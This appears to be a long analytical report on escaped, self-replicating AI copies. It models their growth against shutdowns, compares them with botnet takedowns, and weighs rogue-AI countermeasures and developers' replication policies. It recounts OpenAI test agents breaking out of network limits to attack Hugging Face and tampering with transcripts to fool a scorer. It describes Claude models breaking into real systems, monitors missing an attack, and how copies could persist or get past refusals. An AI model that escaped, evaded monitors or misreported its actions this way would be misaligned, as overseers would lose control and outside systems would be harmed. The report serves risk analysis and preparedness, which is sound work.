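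The shutdown itself can be quick. A model provider can block an account, a cloud provider can suspend a server, an internet provider can disconnect a customer, and an owner can unplug a machine. Police can seize servers and web domains with a warrant, which takes longer but works even when a provider or owner won't cooperate.

Shutting down a copy achieves little if it soon returns. Suppose each copy makes 0.23 new copies a day and defenders shut it down after two days on average. The reproduction number is then 0.46, and the population dies out. Now suppose three out of four copies restart on the same machines soon after being shut down, because nobody changed the stolen password or fixed the flaw. Only a quarter of the shutdowns then count as removals, so the reproduction number quadruples to about 1.85 and the population grows. In general, if a share *r* of the copies that are shut down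 return, the effective removal rate falls from *m* to *m*(1 − *r*).

### How long copies might last in different places

How quickly defenders can complete these steps depends mostly on where the copy runs. The table gives a copy's average life in each of four places and applies the earlier rule that a population shrinks only if a copy's half-life is shorter than the unhindered doubling time.

| Where the copy runs | Average life | Basis | Population shrinks if doubling would take longer than |
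|---|---|---|---|
| Rented or free server, calling a hosted model | 1 day | Assumes the provider recognises the requests | 17 hours |
| Hijacked company server | 10 days | Median time to detect an intruder | 7 days |
| Rented server, with its own weights | 30 days | Assumes nobody acts during a prepaid month | 21 days |
| Home devices | About 790 days | Decline of the Conficker worm | 18 months |

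With a doubling time of three days, only the copies that call a hosted model would die out. The two assumed lifetimes are guesses, and the other two are based on ordinary intruders and malware, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the numbers.

### Copies on hosted models and on servers

If copies depend on a company's model, the company can stop all of them, however many there are, by blocking their requests. It must first tell those requests apart from the ones its customers' own agents send, which *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts will become very difficult.

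If the copies switch to another company's model, that company has to recognise and block them too. According to the essay, only the most sophisticated models could run agents for long periods as of early 2026, but others, including open ones, were likely to follow. Banks and card companies can also cut off the copies' money, although this is harder with cryptocurrency.

No model provider can shut down a copy that runs on a rented server with its own weights. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, said in ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) that there is then "no one to turn you off". Either the AI is paying for the hardware itself, or the people paying for it don't know the AI is there.

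The developer can't turn off a copy running on another company's server, but the company that owns the server can if something draws its attention to the copy. A complaint about one copy could lead the company to others, particularly if it checked the buyer's identity before the purchase and can search for accounts with the same name or payment details. Copies on other companies' servers would keep running until those companies found them and turned them off.

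Some owners of hijacked servers notice a break-in quickly. OpenAI's agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July 2026, and Hugging Face announced five days later that it had detected an attack. A company with a weaker security team might take far longer than the ten-day median. The reproduction number depends more on the average than on the median, and a few very slow owners can raise the average a lot. An owner who finds a copy must also replace every password the intruder could have read, or the copy may come back through a different machine.

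### Home devices and what botnet takedowns achieve

No administrator monitors home devices, and their owners rarely know that anything is wrong. For decades, police and technology companies have fought malware on such devices and on personal computers, mainly by attacking the link between the infected machines and the criminals who control them. Botnet software typically contacts a control server for orders. If defenders seize the server or its web address, the software remains on the devices but receives no more orders.

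The effects of a takedown can be temporary. In 2021, authorities in eight countries seized servers and made arrests in a coordinated action against the Emotet malware, but it was spreading again within a year, according to *Personality Self-Replicators*. Suppose a similar takedown removed 99% of a population of AI copies that doubled every three days. The remaining 1% would return to the original number in fewer than seven doublings, or about 20 days. To keep the population from exceeding its original size, defenders would have to repeat the takedown about every 20 days.

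The Emotet botnet returned because people rebuilt it. If no person is behind a population of AI copies, arrests cannot slow it down, but nobody would relaunch it once the last copy is gone. If the weights are public, however, anyone could start a new population.

Conficker's operators abandoned it, so the worm's half-life of about 18 months is the best evidence on how fast infections disappear through ordinary repairs and replacements alone. That half-life corresponds to a removal rate of about 0.0013 per day. A population that doubled every three days would have a birth rate about 180 times that removal rate.

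The latest large case involves the kind of television box that Anthropic's researchers used in their device study. In late October 2026, Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android boxes, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). The botnet secretly rented out the owners' internet connections and used the boxes for advertising fraud. Google took legal action to shut down the domains and servers that controlled it. Experts involved in the takedown said it would probably also cut the botnet's access to more than 10 million other compromised devices, including karaoke machines.

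However, the malicious software is part of the firmware, the permanent software the box comes with. If an owner uninstalls it, the box reinstalls it at the next restart, according to IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026). Google concluded that the manufacturer, Videostrong, had put it there for profit, so owners can hardly rely on Videostrong for a clean update. Google has banned the company from building certified Android devices, which should reduce the supply of new infected boxes but doesn't clean the existing ones. It is too early to know whether XCPE will come back.

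An earlier botnet of this type, BadBox 2.0, did recover. Red Hot Cyber reports that by March 2025 defenders had disrupted control of 500,000 infected devices. The FBI later said that the botnet was growing again, and Google, in its lawsuit against the operators, counted more than 10 million infected devices as of April 2025. If both counts are right, the disruption reached about 5% of the devices. The botnet regrew largely because people kept buying products that were already infected. This makes it poor evidence of how fast a self-copying program would recover, but it shows that cleaning up devices accomplishes little while the source of infection remains. Google also updated Android's built-in malware protection to block BadBox apps automatically, but the infected devices ran an uncertified version of Android without Google's protections.

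Kimwolf took longer to bring down. ThaiCERT's *Kimwolf Botnet Emerges as a Major Threat* (2026) reports that Black Lotus Labs and its partners disrupted more than 550 control servers of Kimwolf and the related Aisuru botnet between early October 2025 and mid-January 2026. Even so, Kimwolf controlled more than 2 million television boxes by then. On 19 March 2026, more than five months after the first disruptions, American, Canadian and German authorities dismantled the control systems of Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets, which together had compromised more than 3 million devices (Krebs on Security, 2026). The next day, FastNetMon's *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* (2026) reported that a new botnet was already emerging. FastNetMon sells protection against botnet attacks, but its warning fits the history of Emotet and BadBox.

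A takedown would probably have even less effect on AI copies than it had in these cases. SecurityWeek quotes Google as saying that the criminal groups behind BadBox 2.0 shared control servers, which defenders could seize. An AI copy on a group of home devices can decide for itself what to do next, so seizing a control server would not leave it idle. Somebody would have to clean, disconnect or replace the devices. Internet providers are probably in the best position to help because they can warn or disconnect customers whose devices behave strangely, but disconnecting a television box also makes it useless to its owner.

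A copy that needs 15 boxes is vulnerable because losing any one of them disrupts it. At Conficker's removal rate, a group of 15 would lose a box every 53 days on average. If the copy could not replace that box, it would last an average of 53 days instead of 790. That is still more than 12 times the 4.3-day average lifetime at which a population that doubles every three days would stop growing.

### How OpenAI lost track of its agents

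Conditions for detecting the break-in at Hugging Face favoured the defender because the agents ran on OpenAI's own computers. By OpenAI's account, agents in a hacking test got past their network restrictions and reached the internet on 8 July 2026, then compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring led to the discovery on 19 July. The company began to contain the agents the next day, 12 days after they had reached the internet.

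For part of that time, both companies were investigating the same event without knowing it. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The two companies realized on 20 July that they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

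By then most of the attack had ended by itself. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Roughly 1,200 agents had found an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. By the morning of 12 July many runs had finished, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. The agents had also failed to find the information they wanted about how the test was scored.

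OpenAI's own shutdown took longer. It stopped the hacking test on 20 July, reported that all work with the model's family had been shut down by 23 July, and ended all training and inference with the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that had been running with little traffic. OpenAI had missed this version for six days, even though it was searching its own computers and could turn any of them off.

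There had also been earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software server. The responders took the server offline, fixed the known flaws and let testing resume on 7 July, but agents found another way out the next day.

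OpenAI's tools had thus detected the activity several times, but people misjudged it. The clean-up was also incomplete. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access.

OpenAI's account of the intrusion describes stolen credentials, private data and four private code repositories, but no copying of OpenAI's model weights. The agents needed OpenAI's chips throughout, so OpenAI could stop them all once it decided to. If one agent had left behind a copy, and the number of copies had doubled every three days, there would have been 16 after 12 days. If all 700 agents had each left a copy, there would have been about 11,000.

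Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne said in the ABC News article that the cause was negligence. If he is right, better precautions could prevent a repeat at OpenAI. But a copy that left the company would run on the machines of cloud customers and households, many of whom take fewer precautions than an AI company does.

The records investigators depend on may not be fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated misrepresented some of the agents' actions, always on a small scale. These misrepresentations targeted the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without knowing which logs each group examined.

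### Incidents that Anthropic found months later

On 30 July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 old transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR. These included a fourth case, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January and had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

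Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. All four came from the same kind of mistake, a test environment that was connected to the internet although the model had been told it was not.

Each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic learned of the runs only afterwards, so its staff did not cut them short. In one case, an internal research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real. This was partly luck, since the model usually continued when researchers replayed the run. Anthropic's summary of the four incidents mentions no copying of Claude's weights, and each incident involved Claude instances working alone on their assigned task.

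Six months is more than three times as long as the population in the worked example needs to reach half of its 100,000-copy ceiling. This comparison is too harsh on Anthropic, because the January run ended and left little behind except its records, whereas a growing population would keep producing traffic, bills and complaints. But Anthropic could find the January case only because it had the transcripts, and a developer would have no transcripts from a copy running on somebody else's hardware.

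Better monitoring may shorten the delay. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the three cases it had studied in depth, and the monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led them to the same conclusion. All these monitors work only while the developer runs the model.

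### Proposals for a large outbreak

If copies had spread too widely to remove one by one, governments might consider measures that affect whole networks. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes an AI that threatens the survival of the government or of humanity, because no lesser threat could justify the damage these measures would cause.

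The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings would shield many computers, perhaps including those in the most important data centres, and nobody can know the effect without trying it. The pulse could wreck the power grid needed for recovery, and other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate.

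Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but hospitals, banks, emergency services and industrial plants depend on it. It would also be hard. One approach is to disable the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them based in the United States. Stored records would keep most lookups working for about a day. After that, people would lose access to most sites, but a capable AI might still connect using numerical addresses.

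Physically disconnecting networks would be more thorough, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points where they meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, though it would never cut every connection.

An internet shutdown lowers the birth rate in the growth equation but doesn't raise the removal rate. Vermeer likewise notes that a shutdown would contain the AI without eradicating it, and that people would have to coordinate the eradication without the internet. If copies on home devices disappeared only as fast as Conficker did, half would remain after 18 months, and few countries could stay offline that long. A shutdown would therefore help only if defenders could clean machines quickly while it lasted.

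The third option is to release other software against the AI. One version would spread to the same machines and use up their computing power, and another would search for copies of the AI and delete them. Vermeer considers this more likely to work than the other two options, partly because defenders could give their programs whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computing power it could find. But such programs don't exist yet, and they would have to break into computers and spread by themselves, so defenders might lose control of them as well.

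Vermeer concludes that none of the three is a reliable solution and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on plans agreed in advance. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which Vermeer thinks would probably be better wherever authorities can identify the target. They could do so in most plausible outbreaks of large models, because those models need conspicuous hardware. Copies scattered across home devices are harder to locate, but they have so little computing power that they are unlikely to pose a threat that would justify any of these measures.

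Many participants in the RAND exercise were similarly pessimistic, thinking that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because it had already spread so far. But the scenario assumed this spread from the start, so their view is little evidence of how likely it is. Participants prioritized faster analysis of cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan drawn up beforehand.

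Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), focuses on the period before an outbreak becomes that large. It found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers set rules for escalating a warning and rehearse them, and that governments consider mandatory reporting of incidents and keep track of large computing resources. These measures are far less burdensome than a shutdown. The main burdens are staff time, false alarms and some loss of confidentiality for companies and their customers.

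With a clear threshold, the staff on call at OpenAI on 27 June might not have let the test continue. A threshold would matter even more with a replicating population. If the number of copies doubles every three days, defenders who spend ten days deciding whether the situation is an emergency will have about ten times as many copies to remove.

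## How far escaped copies fall behind the strongest systems

The main argument for bounded harm is that escaped copies become obsolete. In the forum debate that Segerie opened in May 2024, a sceptic argued that the copies would have to operate on the fringes of society and keep evading shutdown, while developers with far more computing power kept building better systems. Unless the copies improved just as fast, defenders would soon have much stronger models, and each copy could do less harm every month. The sceptic applied this argument to models of roughly human ability or slightly above, and agreed that an escaped superintelligence would be very dangerous.

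Gedeon, who took the other side, thought the dispute depended mainly on whether the copies' abilities level off or keep growing, and could imagine many scenarios in which they stagnate. The copies could avoid stagnation by training good successors or by getting better models from someone else. They could also stay dangerous without improving if defenders didn't use their own stronger models.

### Training a successor

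Training a competitive model takes far more computing power than running one. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it marks as speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵. The table shows how long two populations from earlier sections would need to do that much computation. One runs on 2 million hijacked household devices, which together have the computing power of about 40 H100s. The other rents 9,500 H100s with income equal to 1% of recorded cybercrime losses. Each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

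| Population | Time to train Kimi K2.5 | Time to train GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Household devices (40 H100s) | 11 years | 130 years |
| Criminal income (9,500 H100s) | 18 days | 200 days |

The criminal population comes much closer than the household devices, but its estimated training times are too short. They cover only the final training run, not the failed experiments before it. They also assume that all 9,500 GPUs sit in one well-connected cluster and that none are used to earn money during the run. Renting such a cluster would attract attention. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so the copies would spend most of a year reproducing a system that developers had already surpassed.

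Copies could save money by training a new model on their own output, but the new model loses much of the original's ability. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tried this with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, one of the smallest pre-trained models. The new model started from random weights and learned from 2 billion tokens of the original's text, which took about two days on a data-centre GPU. Its benchmark scores exceeded chance by about a third as much as the original's did. Larger models cost more to train this way, so copies would probably do better to adjust their existing weights or download new ones.

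### How far public weights trail the frontier

Copies don't need to train anything if somebody publishes better weights. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch measured the gap on the ECI, the general index that Zhou and Freeman used for their forecast about household devices.

The lag is somewhat longer in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on short tasks the model matched closed models released four months earlier, and on simulated attacks against whole networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Open-weight models from most of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight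 models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

Some of these figures may understate how far open models lag, because developers can prepare their models for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. It also finds that the gap has grown since January 2025, whereas AISI found that the gap in hacking was narrowing.

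When the frontier moves quickly, a lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in ability. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had measured. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

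Small models are further behind. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which has 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 on the ECI in February 2026. Closed models had passed that score ten months earlier, with OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The Qwen score is uncertain, with a range of 141 to 151, so the true lag could be several months shorter or longer. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, Qwen 3.5 Flash takes up 17.5 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card. A ten-month lag is consistent with Epoch AI's August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer GPU match the frontier within a year.

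### Copies that switch to newer weights

The argument that escaped copies will become obsolete is strongest if they keep the weights they escaped with. But an agent that can install a model on an unfamiliar machine can probably also install a newer model on the machine it already uses, then give that model its prompt, notes and harness.

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports estimates by Lyptus Research, which measures hacking tasks by how long they take a human. Lyptus estimates that the length of task the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models trail by about 5.7 months. The best open model can therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best models overall can.

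The table shows how many times longer the frontier system's tasks are than the copies' tasks, assuming both trends continue and a population starts with the best open-weight model.

| Time since escape | Copies keep their weights | Copies always switch |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 |
| 6 months | 4 | 2 |
| 1 year | 9 | 2 |
| 2 years | 37 | 2 |

Copies that switch to newer models never catch up with the strongest systems, but the gap doesn't grow. They keep improving in absolute terms, so they become more dangerous to any target whose defences stay the same.

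A copy of a closed frontier system, by contrast, starts ahead of any model it could download, by perhaps four to seven months in hacking. It would gain nothing from switching to a public model until one caught up. Its advantage over ordinary criminals is therefore greatest in its first months, when defenders may not yet know it exists.

Switching costs money because the newest open-weight models are very large. Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz. At half a byte per parameter, its weights need 1,400 gigabytes of memory, or three eight-GPU servers that rent for $1,152 a day at $2 per GPU-hour. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, under a licence that lets anyone use it. It would need about three H100s, which rent for $144 a day at the same rate. Copies running on gaming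 cards or television boxes would have to wait for small models to improve.

The new model might also refuse the old prompt, since it receives its predecessor's task only as text. This is a weak obstacle, because retrying can be enough to overcome refusals. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

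Developers could end the supply of new models to escaped copies by no longer publishing strong ones. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, but only by two weeks (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Even if every company stopped publishing, copies could still use the models that are already public. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's closed models a commercial success. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" but expects them to stay close behind in coding, which is largely what installing a working copy requires.

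### Whether defenders use their better models

Better models help defenders only if defenders use them, and some do. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked with Anthropic early in 2026. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in two weeks, 14 of them serious, and that Mozilla sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. With the stronger Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

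However, a fix protects a machine only once it is running there, and attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and it built working attacks from 8 of them. From 21 fixes to the core of Windows, it built 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. This kind of reverse engineering used to require scarce experts.

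Open-weight models can now do some of this too. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had developed working attacks on six Firefox releases from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to develop, less than three days' rent for an eight-GPU server. If developers publish fixes 14 times as fast and users install them no sooner, escaped copies have more of these openings at any given moment.

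The software developer jyn argues that finding and fixing flaws is now quick and that deploying the fixes is the hard part. Firefox is one of the easier programs to keep patched because its maker is well staffed and it updates itself. Many hospitals run old systems they cannot easily take offline, and the makers of cheap television boxes may never issue an update. Escaped copies don't need to break into well-maintained machines if there are enough neglected ones.

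When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face defended itself partly with GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 was probably weaker than the model the attackers used. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies in the same article that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

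Defenders' better models should thus lower the ceiling on the population of copies by closing off machines that somebody maintains, but they would help much less on neglected machines. If fixes reached 95% of the machines that copies could otherwise use, the ceiling would be 20 times lower. The owners of the remaining 5% would be the least likely to notice a copy, so the removal rate there would probably be low.

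### If developers slow down

The argument so far depends on developers continuing to advance at full speed. If governments or companies slowed frontier development because it had become too dangerous, escaped copies would fall behind more slowly, or catch up.

If frontier development stopped and open-weight developers carried on at their old pace, public weights would catch up in 4 to 10 months, depending on which measure of the lag is right. If frontier development continued at half speed, catching up would take 8 to 20 months. Open-weight developers would probably slow down too, because they learn partly from closed models, and a slowdown agreement might cover them directly. The escaped copies would then have to improve by themselves, which would probably be slow, judging by the training figures above.

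The sceptic in the 2024 debate answered that a world able to slow AI development could easily limit rogue copies too. The sceptic compared worrying about copies to worrying about North Korea's weapons while the United States and China race to build something far more destructive. If those two countries found the will to stop their race, the sceptic argued, they could also deal with North Korea.

Another participant thought it might be considerably harder to cut off the copies than to slow down the companies. A company needs employees and large data centres, which authorities can find, whereas copies supply their own labour. This participant guessed that powerful AIs in the wild might make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work, which would reduce an even chance of success to 40%. Even so, the participant thought there was about a 60% chance that the sceptic was right and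 the copies would remain a comparatively small and solvable problem. The two disagreed mostly about how reassuring those odds were.

Participants also pointed out that if a model left its developer's systems on its own initiative, other instances of that model might have the same tendencies, and some of them could be working inside companies with access to sensitive code and data. Those instances would have far more computing power than the escaped ones, so the sceptic considered them the greater danger.

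How strongly an escaped copy suggests misalignment depends on how often copies escape by accident. Suppose people give a model a 10% chance of being misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Suppose also that a misaligned model leaves a copy outside 20% of the time, while careless engineering produces an outside copy of an aligned model 1% of the time. Finding a copy then raises the chance of misalignment from 10% to 69%. If accidents happen 10% of the time instead, the chance rises only to 18%. A copy that a criminal launched from public weights would be hardly any evidence of misalignment. Investigators would therefore want to find out how a copy got out, as well as remove it.

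### Harms that need numbers and harms that need ability

Falling behind limits some harms more than others. Fraud and spam bring in a little money at a time, so serious damage requires many copies working for a long time, which gives banks and email providers time to improve their filters. In the earlier example, 1,000 copies each cost their victims $100 a day. If better defences halve that amount every six months, total losses come to about $26 million, even if the copies run forever. Copies that pay $48 a day for a GPU would no longer earn enough to cover it after a little more than six months.

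This limit fails if the population grows faster than its members become obsolete. If the harm each copy does halves every six months, it falls by about 2.6% a week. A population that grows by 5% a week, as in the earlier example of compounding, would still do about 2% more harm each week. The limit also applies only partly to stolen computing power. The owner of a hijacked GPU loses the same hours whether the model on it is new or two years old, so obsolescence reduces this harm only if it makes break-ins rarer.

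A severe cyberattack on a power grid, or decisive help with a biological weapon, would require high ability, but it would have to succeed only once. A single capable copy may be able to do what a thousand weaker ones cannot. Later progress by defenders cannot undo the attack, and a person who has received a workable weapon design still has it after the model that produced it is obsolete.

Obsolescence can still reduce the chance that such an event happens at all. Suppose the weekly chance that some copy succeeds starts at 1% and halves every six months as defences improve. The chance of at least one success over all future time is about 31%, with 17 percentage points of that coming from the first six months. If the copies keep switching to newer weights and hold the weekly chance at 1%, the chance of at least one success reaches 41% after one year and 65% after two. The 1% is arbitrary, but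 under either assumption early removal does much more good than the same effort a year later.

Anyone with bad intentions can download a model with public weights and ask it for help. Self-replicating copies of that model add attempts at harm that no person has to organise or pay for, and they may be willing to attack targets that a criminal would avoid as unprofitable. An escaped copy of a closed system adds more, because it makes available an ability that the developer had kept behind safeguards. The evidence on ability is much better for hacking than for weapons, and AISI warns that its measurements of the hacking lag allow no conclusions about other skills.

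### Selection among copies

A population might also improve without new weights or training, through natural selection. For this to happen, copies must reproduce, differ in ways their offspring inherit, and have some of those differences affect how many offspring they leave. Exact copies of a weight file don't differ, so a model that spreads by copying its file replicates but does not evolve, as Hintze points out.

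Hintze observed evolution in very small models inside a sandbox. Each model wrote a text that was both the program for training its offspring and the data they learned from. Occasional mistakes in writing the text were the mutations. In the first version, about 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation in the others was fatal because it broke the program.

Hintze then built a deliberately poor replicator with settings that could mutate without breaking anything. At first, only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. A population of 100 then competed for a fixed budget of computing power, and after 16 generations 92% of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations accounted for the gain, one that made the model slightly wider and one that raised its learning rate.

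In another experiment, a lineage evolved a perfect strategy for a simple game in 107 steps. Anything that selection did not favour decayed. One lineage carried 100 facts that made no difference to its survival, and after 300 steps it could answer questions about only 84 of them. An escaped model might likewise lose any restraint that doesn't help it replicate, provided that the restraint can mutate.

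The results were much worse when the weights themselves mutated. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, most died out as harmful mutations accumulated. Twelve populations survived by disabling their own mutation, so they copied themselves exactly and stopped evolving. None came close to mastering the game.

These models had at most about 1.2 million parameters, far too few to hack a server or earn money. But frontier systems can write such tiny replicators, and so could two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters. Hintze warns that a small replicator bred to exploit a security weakness is within reach. Capable models would most plausibly replicate by copying their weights and then fine-tuning them on text that the copies inherit and vary. Hintze did not test this and knew of nobody who had.

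An AI agent can also inherit things other than weights. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, or selection among existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later agents inherit what earlier ones learned. In the Anthropic study, instances of Qwen3.5-9B received notes and code from their predecessors. This is a small example of Lamarckian evolution, though the researchers arranged the handover and no instance had to compete for survival. Prompts and harnesses could vary in the same way. Agents whose prompts the model refuses would not replicate, so wordings that get past its refusals would spread.

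Even where such selection works, it may be slow. Suppose the population has levelled off at 50,000 copies, as in the second row of the first growth-rate table, and 1% of them have a prompt that makes them replicate 10% more often than the rest. The faster-replicating copies would need about 400 days to become half the population. In the same time, copies that downloaded each new open-weight model would more than quadruple the length of the hacking tasks they could complete.

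## Why developers lowered the priority of this risk, and the warnings of 2026

In 2023, both Anthropic and OpenAI wrote safety rules under which a model's ability to replicate could delay its release or require stronger safeguards. By the end of February 2026, neither company's rules tied these measures to replication. Most of the experiments and break-ins of 2026 came after these changes, so the companies' reasons need checking against what happened that year.

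### How the rules changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. Some abilities trigger a set of safeguards called ASL-3, including tighter security for model weights and stricter controls on use. Air and colleagues recount that autonomous replication was originally one of those triggers. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that doesn't by itself require ASL-3. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 thresholds entirely.

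Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of the policy's eight versions but doesn't explain in its notes why replication became a checkpoint. We can infer that one reason was the company's trouble testing for it. In the October 2024 note, Anthropic admits that it had replaced the policy's "placeholder tasks" for autonomy with others, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first.

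Anthropic's warning level for autonomy was a 50% success rate on five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, and a task counted as passed if one attempt in ten succeeded. A model could reach that level long before it could replicate reliably. Commenters on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* argued about what the company had done. One asked whether it had quietly reinterpreted its original threshold as a warning, and concluded that it had not clearly changed the policy but may have chosen a poor test.

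Anthropic gave only general reasons for version 3.0, such as a wish to "increase the transparency and accountability of our decision-making". The new version requires regular reports that estimate the risk from all of Anthropic's deployed models. Perhaps the company thought these reports would cover replication and make a separate trigger unnecessary, but this too is an inference.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 tracked a category called Model Autonomy, which included replication. At that time the company had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). In April 2025, version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split Model Autonomy into three. AI self-improvement remained a tracked category, while replication and long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction)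 became research categories. OpenAI said the threat models for these two, its accounts of how they would lead to harm, were "not yet sufficiently mature".

OpenAI measures tracked abilities before each major release and must have safeguards ready when a model crosses a threshold. For research categories, it promises only to develop threat models and tests, and to share summaries where feasible. Some research categories still affect how OpenAI handles current models. For example, if a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI can assume a cautious upper limit on its ability. The only response listed for replication is to make it a tracked category, and the framework gives no date or test result that would prompt this.

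Fortune reported that some experts nevertheless praised version 2 for putting more emphasis on replication. Replication did get its own heading, but a model's ability to replicate no longer affected its release.

Google DeepMind made a similar change. Its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a threshold for models that could acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of themselves on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped that threshold and added others for models whose reasoning might let them undermine human control. The company may have come to worry more about deception than copying, but this is an inference from the two texts.

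### Replication and OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI did not publish a criterion-by-criterion assessment of replication.

OpenAI also defines replication narrowly. The category covers a model that survives, copies itself, resists shutdown, gathers resources and commits crimes that add up to severe harm, without using abilities from a tracked category, such as advanced hacking or help with biological weapons.

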